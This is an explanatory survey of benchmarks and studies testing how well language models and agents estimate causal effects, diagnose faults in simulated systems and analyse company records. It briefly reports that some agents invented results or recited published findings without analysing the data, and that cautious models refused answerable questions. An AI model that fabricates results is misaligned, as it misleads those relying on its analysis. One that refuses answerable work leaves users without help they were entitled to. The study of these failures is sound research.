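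Models often defaulted to ordinary regression, which shows how variables move together after adjusting for the recorded ones. For example, one question was how education affects wages. Ordinary regression would compare the wages of men with more and less education, but these men may also differ in ability and family background, which the data don't record. The reference answer instead uses whether a man's county has a four-year college as an instrument, since living near a college makes studying easier.

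Results on tidy data exaggerate how well models will do on real records. GPT-5 mini's method score averaged 82 on both the textbook and the artificial questions but only 54 on the published studies, which have more variables and need more cleaning. Models may also have memorised some of the more famous textbook examples. Asking GPT-5 mini to reason step by step or to work through code didn't help on the published studies. It scored 61 when asked directly and between 50 and 54 with the more elaborate prompts.

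*InterveneBench* (2026), a benchmark on designing social science studies without being given data, objects that CauSciBench supplies the data in advance. This objection is minor for a company that already has its records, but it matters more if the best advice is to collect new data.

### When the right answer is to abstain

Sometimes the data can't answer the question under any study design. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) is a benchmark that includes such questions. A program invents a causal system and generates data from it, and a language model turns the system into a story. The model being tested gets the story and the data, and uses code to answer. If the effect isn't identified, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind wouldn't reveal it, the correct answer is to decline to give an estimate.

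In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate their land, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil permeability affects both the decision to irrigate and the amount of erosion, but nobody has measured it. The average effect of irrigation on erosion across all the farms is therefore not identified.

The subsidy seems to be a good instrument for estimating the effect on farms that irrigate because of it, and using it could well be the right answer on CausalReasoningBenchmark, but this question is about all farms. Similarly, the $10 estimate for the app doesn't measure the effect on customers who would have installed it without an invitation. Leban and colleagues found that the models' most common reasoning error was to conclude that the story identified an effect when it didn't, usually by relying on an instrument. An economist could justify some of those answers by assuming that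 the effect is the same for everyone. A model's answer should include this assumption if it relies on it, because a company might otherwise apply the $10 estimate to its whole customer base.

Leban and colleagues gave twelve models two exams, three times each. The realistic exam's mix of tasks is partly based on published studies, while the hard exam concentrates on effects that are difficult to identify or measure. The table shows the percentage of right-or-wrong tasks that each of eight models passed, including decisions about whether to abstain.

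| Model | Realistic exam | Hard exam | Hard exam, right all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1 | 90.4 | 86.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6 | 85.4 | 81.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5 | 83.9 | 81.4 |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8 | 73.0 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 69.0 | 63.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4 | 65.2 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7 | 64.5 | 57.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2 | 47.4 | 32.0 |

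The realistic exam has only about 34 such tasks, so small differences there mean little. Refusals by Claude Fable 5.1's safety filter also counted as failures on that exam. For the hard exam, Leban and colleagues left out stories that had triggered the filter.

Abstention explains most of the differences between models on the realistic exam. GPT-6 Astra abstained almost exactly when it should have. Several other models answered nearly every answerable question correctly but abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. On the hard exam, weaker and more cautious models also refused questions they could have answered, and GPT-5.5 did this more often than it answered questions it should have refused. Telling every model to be more careful would therefore make some of them less useful.

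The models were also too confident about the size of effects. Their 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time, and in three quarters of the misses the interval was in roughly the right place but too narrow. GPT-6 Astra passed the most right-or-wrong tasks on the hard exam but came fourth overall, largely because of its intervals, which were its main weakness. A company that budgets for the worst case in such an interval may find that the real result is worse.

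### Failures in current models

The four benchmarks give models different starting points, and only CausalDS includes models from late 2026.

| Benchmark | What the model starts with | What earns a good score | Among the newest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPitfalls | Artificial data, with or without hints | Spotting a trap and correcting for it | o4-mini |
| CauSciBench | Real, textbook and artificial data | Choosing the method and variables, and estimating the effect | GPT-5 mini |
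| CausalReasoningBenchmark | Real data and a study description | Specifying the whole design, and estimating the effect | GPT-5.3 |
| CausalDS | Artificial data and a story that gives the causal links | A good estimate, or abstention when there can't be one | GPT-6 Astra |

Every model tested on CausalDS still gives overconfident intervals. Most also still claim that an effect is identified without support, although GPT-6 Astra now makes few such claims. On real studies, GPT-5.3 still left out instruments and necessary adjustments. Newer models may do better on real studies, but CausalDS can't show this because real studies, unlike its problems, don't come with a story that lists their causes.

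The evidence that models rely on a brand name instead of the data, or miss Simpson's paradox without a hint, comes only from models released in 2025 or earlier. The evidence that models default to ordinary regression also comes from older models. That tendency has probably weakened, since GPT-5.3 usually identified when a question needed another design.

It is less clear whether current models would suspect a confounder that nobody has mentioned. On the realistic exam, the twelve models reconstructed the causal graph perfectly in 606 of 612 attempts, but the stories described every link, including those from unmeasured factors.

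## Finding the true cause in a simulated system

A manager whose output has dropped has no list of causal links like those in CausalDS's stories, so she has to choose which of many possible causes to test. A model that answers causal questions well might still test the wrong causes and recommend a useless fix. Researchers can check for this in a simulated system, because they know the true cause and can try the model's proposed fix.

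In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) at the University of California San Diego and Amazon built simulated systems. They tested agents, which are language models that act in steps, using tools such as code or experiments. In ACED-REPAIR, an agent must find out why a production system is failing and recommend a fix. In ACED-QUERY, it answers causal questions the researchers have already posed.

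### A greenhouse with about 25 controls

One ACED-REPAIR system is a greenhouse whose yield has fallen. The agent gets a list of 26 measurements and about 25 controls, with their usual levels and ranges, and a description of when the loss began. It doesn't see the equations that connect them.

The true cause is the irrigation frequency, which is about 12 pulses a day instead of the best setting of 25.6. The wrong frequency keeps the plants from absorbing micronutrients, which damages their leaves and lowers the yield. No measurement records the nutrient problem directly, but dead leaf tissue is a sign of it.

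Two decoys, canopy temperature and soil moisture, also correlate with yield but don't affect it. All three depend on which planting a unit belongs to, which the agent can't see. Some of the controls are misleading too. Three relieve the leaf damage without removing its cause, and three others reduce the yield at high doses.

On each turn the agent does one of four things:

- It measures 400 units as they currently run.
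- It intervenes, setting any combination of controls to any values on a fresh batch of 400 units.
- It runs code on the data it has collected.
- It submits its answer, which ends the investigation.

The agent has 15 experiments and 32 turns. On each turn, it sees only the latest result and its own notes, though its code can reopen earlier data. A successful agent might raise the irrigation frequency on one batch and lower it on another, see the yield improve only in the first, and use its remaining experiments to find the best frequency.

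Chen and colleagues then apply the recommended fix to the hidden model and calculate the share of the possible improvement that it recovers:

B = (result with the fix − result with no fix) / (result with the best fix − result with no fix)

A fix passes if B is at least 0.9. In the greenhouse, the right irrigation frequency raises the yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week, so a passing fix has to reach roughly 1,005. The agent must also give a causal account by naming the measurement that reveals the hidden cause, listing the decoys, and stating whether raising each effective control helps or harms. Chen and colleagues accept an answer only if both the fix and the account pass.

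### Results by model and type of fault

On 54 systems, 43% of GPT-6 Astra's answers were accepted, compared with 32% of GPT-6.1 Sol's and 17% of Claude Opus 5.5's, averaged over three runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models scored below 4%. GPT-6.1 Sol's three runs scored 43%, 22% and 31% on the same systems, so the size of its gap with GPT-6 Astra is uncertain.

The systems contain nine types of fault. The table gives the percentage that each model fixed, whether or not its account was right.

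| What makes the system hard to repair | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confounder makes a decoy look causal | 53 | 61 | 61 |
| Selection bias distorts the records | 58 | 56 | 50 |
| The records suggest the opposite direction | 38 | 56 | 39 |
| Only one control reaches the hidden cause (the greenhouse) | 65 | 83 | 61 |
| One control improves the reported outcome but not the true one | 72 | 78 | 72 |
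| Both too little and too much do harm | 37 | 72 | 61 |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 3 | 61 | 50 |
| Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| A treatment helps one group and harms another, and there is a second cause | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Claude Opus 5.5's figures cover 60 systems of each type. The GPT figures come from six systems, each tried three times, so 6% is one success in 18 attempts.

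The near-zero rates for two independent causes are partly due to the scoring. If each cause accounts for half of the loss, an agent that fixes only one recovers 50% and fails, even though that recovery would be useful to a company. But the agents also seldom recommended fixes for both causes. In the systems with two groups, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote exactly the right policy for the groups three times, and each time it left out the fix for the second cause. A manager can guard against this by asking how much of the loss the first fix would recover.

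### A simple script does nearly as well

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with a script that contains no language model. The script takes one batch of observational data and ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with the outcome. It then tests the top three in both directions and searches for the best dose of the most promising one or two.

The script fixed 51% of the 54 systems, and GPT-6 Astra fixed 53%. On the full set of 540, the script fixed 52.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 36.5%. Correlations are therefore useful for choosing what to test, provided that the decision about what to do is based on an experiment. Because the script tries both directions, it can still fix a system when the correlation has the wrong sign. However, it never fixed a system with two independent causes or two groups, and it was poor at stating the mechanism.

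The comparison somewhat favours the script, because it keeps all its data in memory and its writers knew what kinds of fault to expect. When GPT-6 Astra could see the whole history of its investigation, it fixed 65% of the systems, compared with 50% to 59% in its ordinary runs. Claude Opus 5.5 also improved, from 39% to 52%, while GPT-6.1 Sol barely changed.

### Where the investigations stopped

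The next table shows the percentage of systems in which an agent reached each stage on its first run. An effective control is one that acts on the true cause.

| Model | Tested an effective control alone | Tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also gave a correct account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
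| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67 | 63 | 33 | 33 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| All 12 models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 20 | 11 |

The two GPT models nearly always found an effective control. When they failed, they had usually missed a second control or the right dose. Claude Opus 5.5 more often failed to test an effective control, or tested it only in the wrong direction. Agents could recognise a working fix once they had run it, and they recommended it 95% of the time.

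Explaining the fix was harder, and only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct explanation. GPT-6.1 Sol correctly explained 23 of its 27 working fixes, and Claude Opus 5.5 correctly explained 9 of its 21. Chen and colleagues do not report how often failed fixes came with a correct explanation.

In *CausaLab*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that agents could predict well with inaccurate causal graphs, and predict less well with more accurate ones. The agents study one simulated crystal, then predict the resonance frequency of another that follows the same hidden equations. With only observational records of systems with six variables, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time, but its causal graphs had an F1 score of only 0.47. When it could also intervene, the F1 score rose to 0.80, but its prediction accuracy fell to 80%.

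The mismatch reversed when Yang and colleagues replaced straight-line relationships with curved ones. GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell from 48% to 24%, while its graphs were at least as good as before. It roughly identified which variables mattered, but not how much each one did.

Many of these agents also stopped too early. They used about half of their intervention budget in both successful and failed runs, and the failed runs tended to end with a hypothesis that contradicted the agent's own data. Making GPT-5 mini check its hypothesis against its data before answering raised its accuracy from 48% to 60%.

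### When the question names the comparison

In ACED-QUERY, the agent can also collect data and run experiments, but the question specifies what to compare. In one task, the agent has to find a change to a screening programme that would detect disorders earlier without adding to the burden of false positives, so it has to compare the possible changes on those two outcomes. An expanded metabolic panel raises early detection from 64.5% to 88.6% and leaves false positives almost unchanged.

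There are 50 yes-or-no questions and 70 harder tasks, which ask for decisions or for lists of causes or effects. The table shows each model's best percentage across three agent designs, next to the percentage of its ACED-REPAIR answers that Chen and colleagues accepted.

| Model | QUERY, yes-or-no | QUERY, harder tasks | REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 94 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | 91 | 13 |
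| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 90 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 77 | 43 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92 | 77 | 32 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the clearest example of a model that answers causal questions well but can't find a fault. But the two GPT models lead on ACED-REPAIR and trail on ACED-QUERY, so neither test is simply a harder version of the other. ACED-REPAIR adds hidden causes and doses, and ACED-QUERY allows only four turns, so the gap between the scores doesn't measure how hard it is to choose what to test.

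In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated the two skills more cleanly. Their agents had to identify the direct causes of an outcome among variables with meaningless names. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received ready-made experimental results for 15 systems. It found exactly the right causes in 14 systems when each experiment had changed one variable and held the others fixed, but in 9 when the experiments had let the other variables respond.

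Agents did much worse when they had to buy their own data. On the smallest budget, they identified exactly the right causes only 17% of the time, and 90% of the errors involved variables they had never tested. With 125 times the budget, they reached 78%, and most of the remaining errors came from experiments that had not held the other variables fixed. Across 3,802 runs with linear relationships, 94.4% of the errors whose source Liu and colleagues could identify came from the design of the experiments rather than the interpretation of results.

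Part of that figure matters less to a company. Suppose an advertisement brings people to a website and the visits lead to sales. A manager needs to know the advertisement's total effect on sales, which an experiment that changes only the advertisement can measure. In this benchmark, naming the advertisement as a cause of sales would be an error, because it works only through the visits. Failing to test a possible cause at all is a problem both in the benchmark and in a company.

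A written five-step procedure helped three models that had never run a controlled experiment. With it, they ran between 2.7 and 4.5 experiments per system on average and found exactly the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of systems. GPT-6 Astra reached 100% without the procedure. Limiting how much data an agent could buy at once also raised success from 21% to 64%, because it kept the agent from choosing a poor sample size.

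### Faulty goods in a supply chain

Companies often have to diagnose a problem from existing records because they can't experiment. *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues, 2026) simulates a supply chain in which goods pass from producers through a wholesaler to stores and customers. Some producers deliver poor batches of certain products. No column records quality, so the agent has to trace deliveries and connect them with later changes in orders and sales. It then lists the combinations of producer and product that caused the problem.

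The score is the number of correct combinations in the agent's list, divided by the number of distinct combinations across its list and the true list. If four combinations are faulty and an agent lists three of them plus one that isn't faulty, it scores 3/5, or 0.6.

Across 300 runs with 15 model configurations, the average score was 0.36. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.87 at its highest reasoning effort but 0.37 at low effort. GPT-5.2 came second with 0.65. Redundant summary tables and a clearer prompt made little difference to the average, but a weaker quality signal lowered it from 0.41 to 0.23. All of these models predate the GPT-6 family, so current ones may well do better.

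Several configurations also scored inconsistently from run to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort averaged 0.10, and the spread of its scores implies that it got zero in 16 of its 20 runs and averaged about 0.5 in the other four. Łabędzki and colleagues multiply each average by a penalty for inconsistency, which reduces GPT-5.4's 0.87 to 0.70. They took the penalty's constants from a theory of how people weigh financial losses, so the exact figure means little. Still, a manager who runs such an analysis only once can't tell whether she got one of the good runs, but she can easily check how much the results vary by running it several times.

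### What random causal roles remove

Chen and colleagues give the controls in ACED-REPAIR realistic names but assign their causal roles at random. Irrigation frequency may be the fault in one greenhouse and have no effect in another. A model therefore can't succeed by recalling what usually matters in greenhouses, which answers the causal parrots objection.

Random roles also remove knowledge that a real analyst would rightly use. With about 25 controls and 15 experiments, an agent can't test every control on its own. A grower who could rule out all but six could test each of those in both directions and still have three experiments left to find the dose. Prior knowledge can even mislead an agent in these systems, as in the greenhouse above, where soil moisture doesn't affect yield even though most growers would expect it to.

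*TraceBench* (Bendinelli, Dox and Holz, 2026) measured how much such knowledge helps agents in simple mechanical systems. The agents examined recordings of, for example, a bouncing ball, and had to identify which property, if any, had changed partway through, such as gravity or the ball's mass. Removing the description of the system and the names of the measurements and possible answers lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy from 83% to 51% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 56% to 31%. Removing the worked examples instead did not lower either model's accuracy.

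ACED-REPAIR scores probably understate what agents can do in a familiar business, where the causes that experience suggests are often the right ones. The scores better indicate how agents would handle unusual faults, where relying on experience would lead them to the wrong control. Chen and colleagues suggest building systems in which domain knowledge narrows the search without revealing the answer. The supply-chain simulation is closer to this because its goods move much as they would in a real supply chain, but its agents could not run experiments.

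## Estimating effects from a company's own records

Companies often want to know what a campaign achieved after running it without an experiment. They then have to estimate the effect from their records, and may ask a language model to do it. A fair standard for the model is how accurately skilled statisticians can estimate effects from similar records. Researchers can measure this in advertising by taking a campaign that had a randomised trial, setting the control group aside, and checking whether estimates from the remaining records match the trial's result.

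### What statisticians could not recover at Facebook

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, did this for 663 trials that advertisers ran on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020. Each trial randomly split the target audience into a test group, which Facebook could show the advertisement, and a control group, which never saw it. About 77% of the test group saw the advertisement. The trials measured lift, which is the extra purchases (or page views, or items put in a basket) among people who saw the advertisement, as a percentage of the number that would have occurred without it.

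Gordon and his co-authors then ignored the control groups and compared people in each test group who saw the advertisement with people who didn't. An advertiser without a trial would have to make the same comparison. They used two methods to adjust for more than 5,000 features, including age, interests, earlier purchases and Facebook's estimate of how likely each user was to respond. Matching compared users who had a similar predicted probability of seeing the advertisement. Double machine learning also predicted each user's outcome and combined the two predictions.

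| Median lift | Trial | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as page views | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Suppose the people who saw a campaign made 1,050 purchases. If the lift was 5%, the advertisements caused 50 of them. An analyst who reported a lift of 24% would credit the advertisements with about 203, and one who reported 64% would credit them with about 410.

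Errors for individual campaigns were often larger than the medians suggest. For final steps, the typical gap between double machine learning and the trial was 57 percentage points. Gordon and colleagues reported 62 points in the version published in 2023, with a median trial lift of 6%. Some of this gap is noise in the trials, a quarter of which were too small to detect a lift of 10% reliably. But in three quarters of the comparisons, the difference between the two estimates was statistically significant. Double machine learning came closer to the trial result than the raw comparison did about four times out of five, but the remaining errors were still too large.

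Gordon and colleagues call this more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Facebook holds an auction each time it has space for an advertisement, and it favours users it predicts are likely to respond, updating those predictions constantly. It doesn't usually keep the details of each auction, so analysts can't fully adjust for them. The errors were worse for campaigns aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, many of whom would probably have bought anyway.

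Estimates of the returns to search advertising have the same weakness. In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015), Blake, Nosko and Tadelis describe experiments in which eBay switched off its search advertisements for some users or regions and kept them for others. The returns were a fraction of non-experimental estimates. Advertisements that appeared when people searched for eBay by name had no measurable short-term benefit, since most of those people clicked the free link instead.

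These studies did not test language models, but they show a limit on what one could achieve. A model that applied double machine learning flawlessly to Facebook's records would still report a median lift of 24% where the trials found 5%. It could do better only by pointing out that the records omit the auctions and recommending a trial. Facebook is a hard case, though, because it chooses its audience partly by how likely people are to respond. A shop that emails customers by a simple rule, and has recorded everything the rule uses, is in a much better position to estimate effects from its records.

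### How Netflix divides the work

*A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026) describes oci-agent, an agent that Netflix built for this kind of analysis and released as open-source software in June 2026. Since then, it has carried out more than 100 analyses a month at the company, on questions such as whether playing a Netflix game makes members more likely to keep subscribing.

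A person, usually a data scientist, writes the plan and remains accountable for the result. She starts by imagining the ideal A/B test (a randomised comparison of two versions), even if Netflix could never run it. Her plan names the treatment, the outcome and the possible confounders. A language model then carries out the plan as the "actor", working in a prepared notebook with statistical software that people have already vetted. As the "critic", it reads the results, looks for flaws and suggests improvements. The data scientist can inspect and rerun every step.

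The notebook includes two checks on whether the comparison is fair:

- **Balance:** For each recorded characteristic, the treated and untreated groups should differ by less than 0.2 standard deviations, if necessary after reweighting. If players watched 12 hours a week before the game came out, other members watched 10, and the standard deviation is 8, the difference is 0.25 and the check fails.
- **Overlap:** Each member's estimated probability of getting the treatment, known as the propensity score, should lie between 0.1 and 0.9. This tests the positivity condition from the email example, that every kind of member includes both players and non-players.

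Neither check can detect a confounder that Netflix didn't record.

### The estimator, term by term

For each member, T is 1 if she got the treatment and 0 if she didn't, Y is her outcome, and X is what Netflix knew about her beforehand. The actor fits models that predict the outcome with treatment, μ₁(X), and without it, μ₀(X). Another model gives the propensity score, e(X). Each member then gets a score:

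φ = μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) + T(Y − μ₁(X)) / e(X) − (1 − T)(Y − μ₀(X)) / (1 − e(X))

The estimated effect is the average of φ over all members. The difference μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) is the effect that the outcome models predict for a member with characteristics X. The next term applies only to treated members. It is the gap between the actual and predicted outcomes, weighted more heavily when few similar members were treated. The last term makes the same correction for untreated members, with more weight when few similar members went untreated.

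The shop's email campaign shows how the corrections work. Suppose the outcome models overlook loyalty and predict a purchase rate of 25.75% for anyone who got the email and 9.17% for anyone who didn't. The predicted effect is then the misleading 16.58 points. Suppose also that the propensity model is right, and gives loyal customers a 3/4 chance of getting the email and occasional customers a 1/6 chance. Among emailed customers, the loyal ones bought more than predicted and the occasional ones less. The occasional ones count for more because so few of them got the email, so this correction averages −8.75 points. The correction for the other customers subtracts another 5.83:

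16.58 − 8.75 − 5.83 = 2

The estimate of 2 is the true effect, even though the outcome models were wrong. If the outcome models had been right and the propensity model wrong, the prediction errors would have averaged zero within each kind of customer, and the estimate would still have been 2. Statisticians therefore call the estimator doubly robust.

But if the shop never recorded loyalty, both models are wrong and the formula returns 16.58. Double machine learning at Facebook used the same kind of formula and failed in this way. Like that study, oci-agent assumes the records include every important confounder.

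### A polished report and an estimate a quarter of the size

Netflix wanted to know whether a new kind of entertainment, which Chou and colleagues call Type X, makes members more likely to stay. The outcome was whether members were still subscribed two months after the period in which Netflix recorded their use of Type X. The plan adjusted for members' earlier use of Type X and the amount of video they watched, among other things.

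Claude Sonnet 4.6, given only this plan and the data, ran an ordinary linear regression with the listed controls and wrote a polished report. Chou and colleagues call its approach defensible. They then gave the same plan to oci-agent, which also ran on Sonnet 4.6 and produced an estimate only 25% as large.

They attribute the gap to early-adopter bias. Early adopters tend to differ from everyone else, and here they may have been heavy Netflix users or devoted fans of the titles involved, who would have stayed anyway. The overlap check failed because the vast majority of members had a tiny estimated probability of using Type X. The critic flagged this, and the workflow removed everyone whose propensity score was below 0.1 or above 0.9. The exact cut-off mattered little, since the estimate was already fairly stable when the workflow removed only members with scores below 0.005 or above 0.995.

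The smaller figure is probably more trustworthy, but no trial shows which one is right. The two figures also describe different people. Sonnet's regression was meant to cover all members, while the trimmed estimate covers only those who could plausibly have been in either the Type X group or the comparison group. Type X may have a smaller effect on those members than on others, in which case part of the gap isn't bias. If Netflix promoted Type X to everyone, most of the people it reached would be members the smaller estimate leaves out.

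Netflix can't randomly decide who enjoys Type X, but it could promote Type X to a random selection of members and use the promotion as an instrument. Until then, any report of the estimate has to include the caveat about who it covers. The workflow requires the critic to write this caveat into the report, which is a sensible precaution because Okumura found that models often omit such warnings when the user wants advice.

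In another case, Netflix compared two related treatments that each appeared to improve retention when the agent analysed them separately. When the agent analysed them together, the effect of the rarer one shrank towards statistical insignificance, so part of its apparent benefit probably came from members who had also received the other treatment. A manager who asked only about the rarer treatment would have got a misleading answer, because the agent's plan would have left out the other treatment, which was a confounder.

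### Five levels of support

Chou and colleagues also tested the workflow on artificial data with known effects, from a 2016 competition for causal inference methods. They gave Sonnet 4.6 the same analysis plans with five levels of support:

1. The plan, a small sample of the data and the location of the full file, but no way to run code.
2. The plan with the full data pasted into the prompt.
3. The ability to write and run its own code.
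4. The same, with an instruction to use double machine learning.
5. The full oci-agent workflow.

On ten datasets, the answers at the first level were unrelated to the true effects. With the full workflow, the same model recovered the true effect in nine of the ten, and its estimates and intervals were better than at any other level. The comparison with the fourth level is the most useful because the model already knew which method to use there. As with GPT-5.3 on CausalReasoningBenchmark, naming a suitable method wasn't enough to get the details right.

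The critic used the checks to grade estimates from 231 datasets, passing 192 and rejecting 39. The estimates it passed had much smaller errors and more reliable intervals. A company could use such a grade to decide which estimates to act on, but only where unrecorded confounders are unlikely, since these datasets had none.

### The disguised job-training data

The harder test used data about real people. In the 1970s, a randomised trial in the United States found that a job-training programme for disadvantaged workers raised their 1978 earnings by an average of $1,794. The economist Robert LaLonde later used the programme to test observational methods. Researchers replace the trial's control group with people from national surveys, most of whom earned far more than the trainees, and check whether a method can still recover the trial's estimate.

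| Comparison group | Raw difference in earnings | Median error with oci-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Panel Study of Income Dynamics | −$15,205 | 52% |
| Current Population Survey | −$8,498 | 19% |

On an effect of $1,794, these errors would be about $930 and $340. They are much smaller than the errors from raw comparisons, which make the training look very harmful, but an error of 52% could still reverse a decision about whether a programme pays for itself. Chou and colleagues repeated the test on 20 resampled versions of each dataset. The critic did not certify the result for the first comparison group in 19 of the 20, because so few people in the survey resembled the trainees. When Sonnet wrote its own code, whether or not it was told to use double machine learning, its errors weren't reliably below 100%, which is the error from always answering "no effect".

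LaLonde's data are famous, so a model could have memorized the answer. To prevent this, Chou and colleagues resampled the rows, renamed the columns and added a fixed amount to the trainees' earnings, which moved the true effect by up to twice its original size in either direction. When Sonnet had the full data in its prompt, its estimates rose by about 80 cents for every dollar of added effect and were almost never close to the original $1,794. A model repeating a memorized answer would have given the same figure whatever was added, so Sonnet was using the data, even though these estimates were poor.

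The people who built oci-agent ran these tests themselves, mostly on one mid-range model. The strongest models of late 2026 may need less support. Even so, a fixed notebook is easier for a colleague to check than code a model wrote from scratch, however good the model is. Chou and colleagues report that Anthropic, which makes Claude, also requires a person to certify any analysis meant for its leadership.

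### The same data, many analysts

A company that lets agents choose their own methods may get a different answer each time. Bertran and colleagues studied nearly 5,000 automated analyses and found that a user's instructions could strongly affect the conclusion, but the agents also disagreed when the instructions were the same. One task was to find out whether Americans who watch more television news have policy views that match their ideology more closely. Every agent estimated the same quantity from the same survey data. Even among analyses that passed an audit, some estimates were positive and others negative.

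The differences came from ordinary choices, such as how many variables to adjust for, which type of regression to use and whether to pool the survey years. Mistakes were also common. Under neutral instructions, the audit rejected 5% of the analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.5, 19% of those by Qwen3 235B and 29% of those by each of the other two models. Sonnet 4.5 was also the auditor, so its rejection rate may be slightly too low. In early trials, some agents invented their results, and others repeated published findings from memory without analysing the data.

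People disagree in much the same way. When 29 teams of researchers tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine didn't. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, at least five analysts independently reanalysed each of 100 published studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result within a set tolerance. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) find in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* that AI agents reproduce much of the variation among human researchers.

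The confidence interval in a single report leaves out the variation between analysts. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) cites a study of 164 finance research teams in which the spread between teams was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within one team's analysis. If the two sources of error are equal and independent, the total uncertainty is √2 times what the interval shows, or about 40% more. Agents make this spread easy to measure, since a company can run the same question 20 times with different models and compare the results.

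A narrow spread of estimates is only partly reassuring, because twenty agents working from the same records are all missing the same confounders. At Facebook, both methods usually overestimated the effect of advertising, so averaging their estimates would not have brought the answer close to the trial results.

### Asking a model to play the customers

Some companies test changes on simulated customers, hoping to avoid both analyzing their records and waiting for an experiment. They give a language model two versions of a page, and it predicts how people would respond to each. The company can assign the versions at random and run as many tests as it likes. But these tests measure the effect on the model's answers, which may differ from the effect on people.

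*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026), a paper from Spotify, compares the two using headline tests that the website Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. Upworthy showed randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same article. The paper uses 417 tests in which one headline was a question and the other wasn't. The headlines also differed in other ways, so the results show the effect of question headlines as Upworthy wrote them but can't isolate the effect of asking a question.

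They asked GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to predict each headline's click rate, and averaged ten answers. They also tried calibrating the predictions, which means using real click rates from other tests to learn how predicted rates relate to actual ones.

| Source of the estimate | Change in clicks per 10,000 views | Share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real visitors | −11.6 | 100% |
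| Model's raw predictions | −4.5 | 39% |
| Calibrated with linear regression | −5.6 | 48% |
| Calibrated with gradient-boosted trees | −7.2 | 62% |
| Calibrated with a random forest | −7.9 | 68% |

The model got the direction of the effect right but made it far too small. Persson and colleagues write that the two flexible methods in the last rows close the gap, but those methods' estimates are still about a third too small. The remaining difference is within the range that chance could explain, but that range is wide with 417 tests.

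The paper suggests that the raw estimate is too small because of randomness in the model's answers. Its mathematics supports this explanation for calibrated estimates, where noise in the predictions weakens the learned relationship. It doesn't explain the raw estimate, though, because random noise makes a difference between two averages less precise but doesn't systematically shrink it. GPT-4o mini more likely underestimated how much question headlines put readers off. It doesn't seem to have memorised the headlines, since it could rarely complete one from its first four words.

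Calibration works only under two conditions. First, among people with the same model prediction and the same other recorded characteristics, responses must not depend on which version they saw. Second, the relationship between predictions and real behaviour must be the same in the new test as in the old ones. A company can look for violations in past experiments, but it can't confirm either condition for a new kind of change without testing that change on people. In one of the paper's simulations, calibration on familiar treatments gave an estimate of about 0.58 for a new treatment whose true effect was 0.72. Persson and colleagues conclude that tests on simulated customers are "correct only by assumption", and that the assumptions are hardest to defend where the method could save the most.

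In *From More to Better*, Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026) report on a meeting of researchers from universities and from companies including Netflix, Spotify, OpenAI and Anthropic. The participants still disagreed about whether simulated evidence can replace live experiments, but broadly agreed that the standard for such evidence should depend on its use. A model that narrows 200 headlines to ten can pick out the promising ones even if it gets every effect size wrong, but a model that decides what to launch has to get the sizes right. For screening, Chou and colleagues recommend running live tests on a random sample of the ideas the model rejected, since a company that tests only the ideas the model selected won't learn whether it rejected good ones.

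## Two views on requiring a stated mechanism

A stated mechanism is a written account of the steps through which a cause supposedly produces an outcome. A company that can't run an experiment can at least ask the model for one before acting on its forecast. Supporters of requiring a stated mechanism think it makes errors easier to find, while critics think it mostly makes them more convincing.

### What a mechanism adds to a number

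Suppose a model is given the records of the shop's email campaign and forecasts that 25.75% of emailed customers will buy. A manager can check the forecast only by waiting for the purchases, and it will look right as long as the marketing team keeps emailing mostly loyal customers. If the model must also explain why only 9.17% of the other customers bought, it has to choose between explanations with different consequences.

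| What to check | If the email persuades people to buy | If the team picks people who buy anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase rates in the week before the email | About equal in the two groups | About 26% and 9% |
| Loyal customers with and without the email | A gap of about 17 points | No gap |
| Customers emailed at random, compared with the rest | A gap of about 17 points | No gap |

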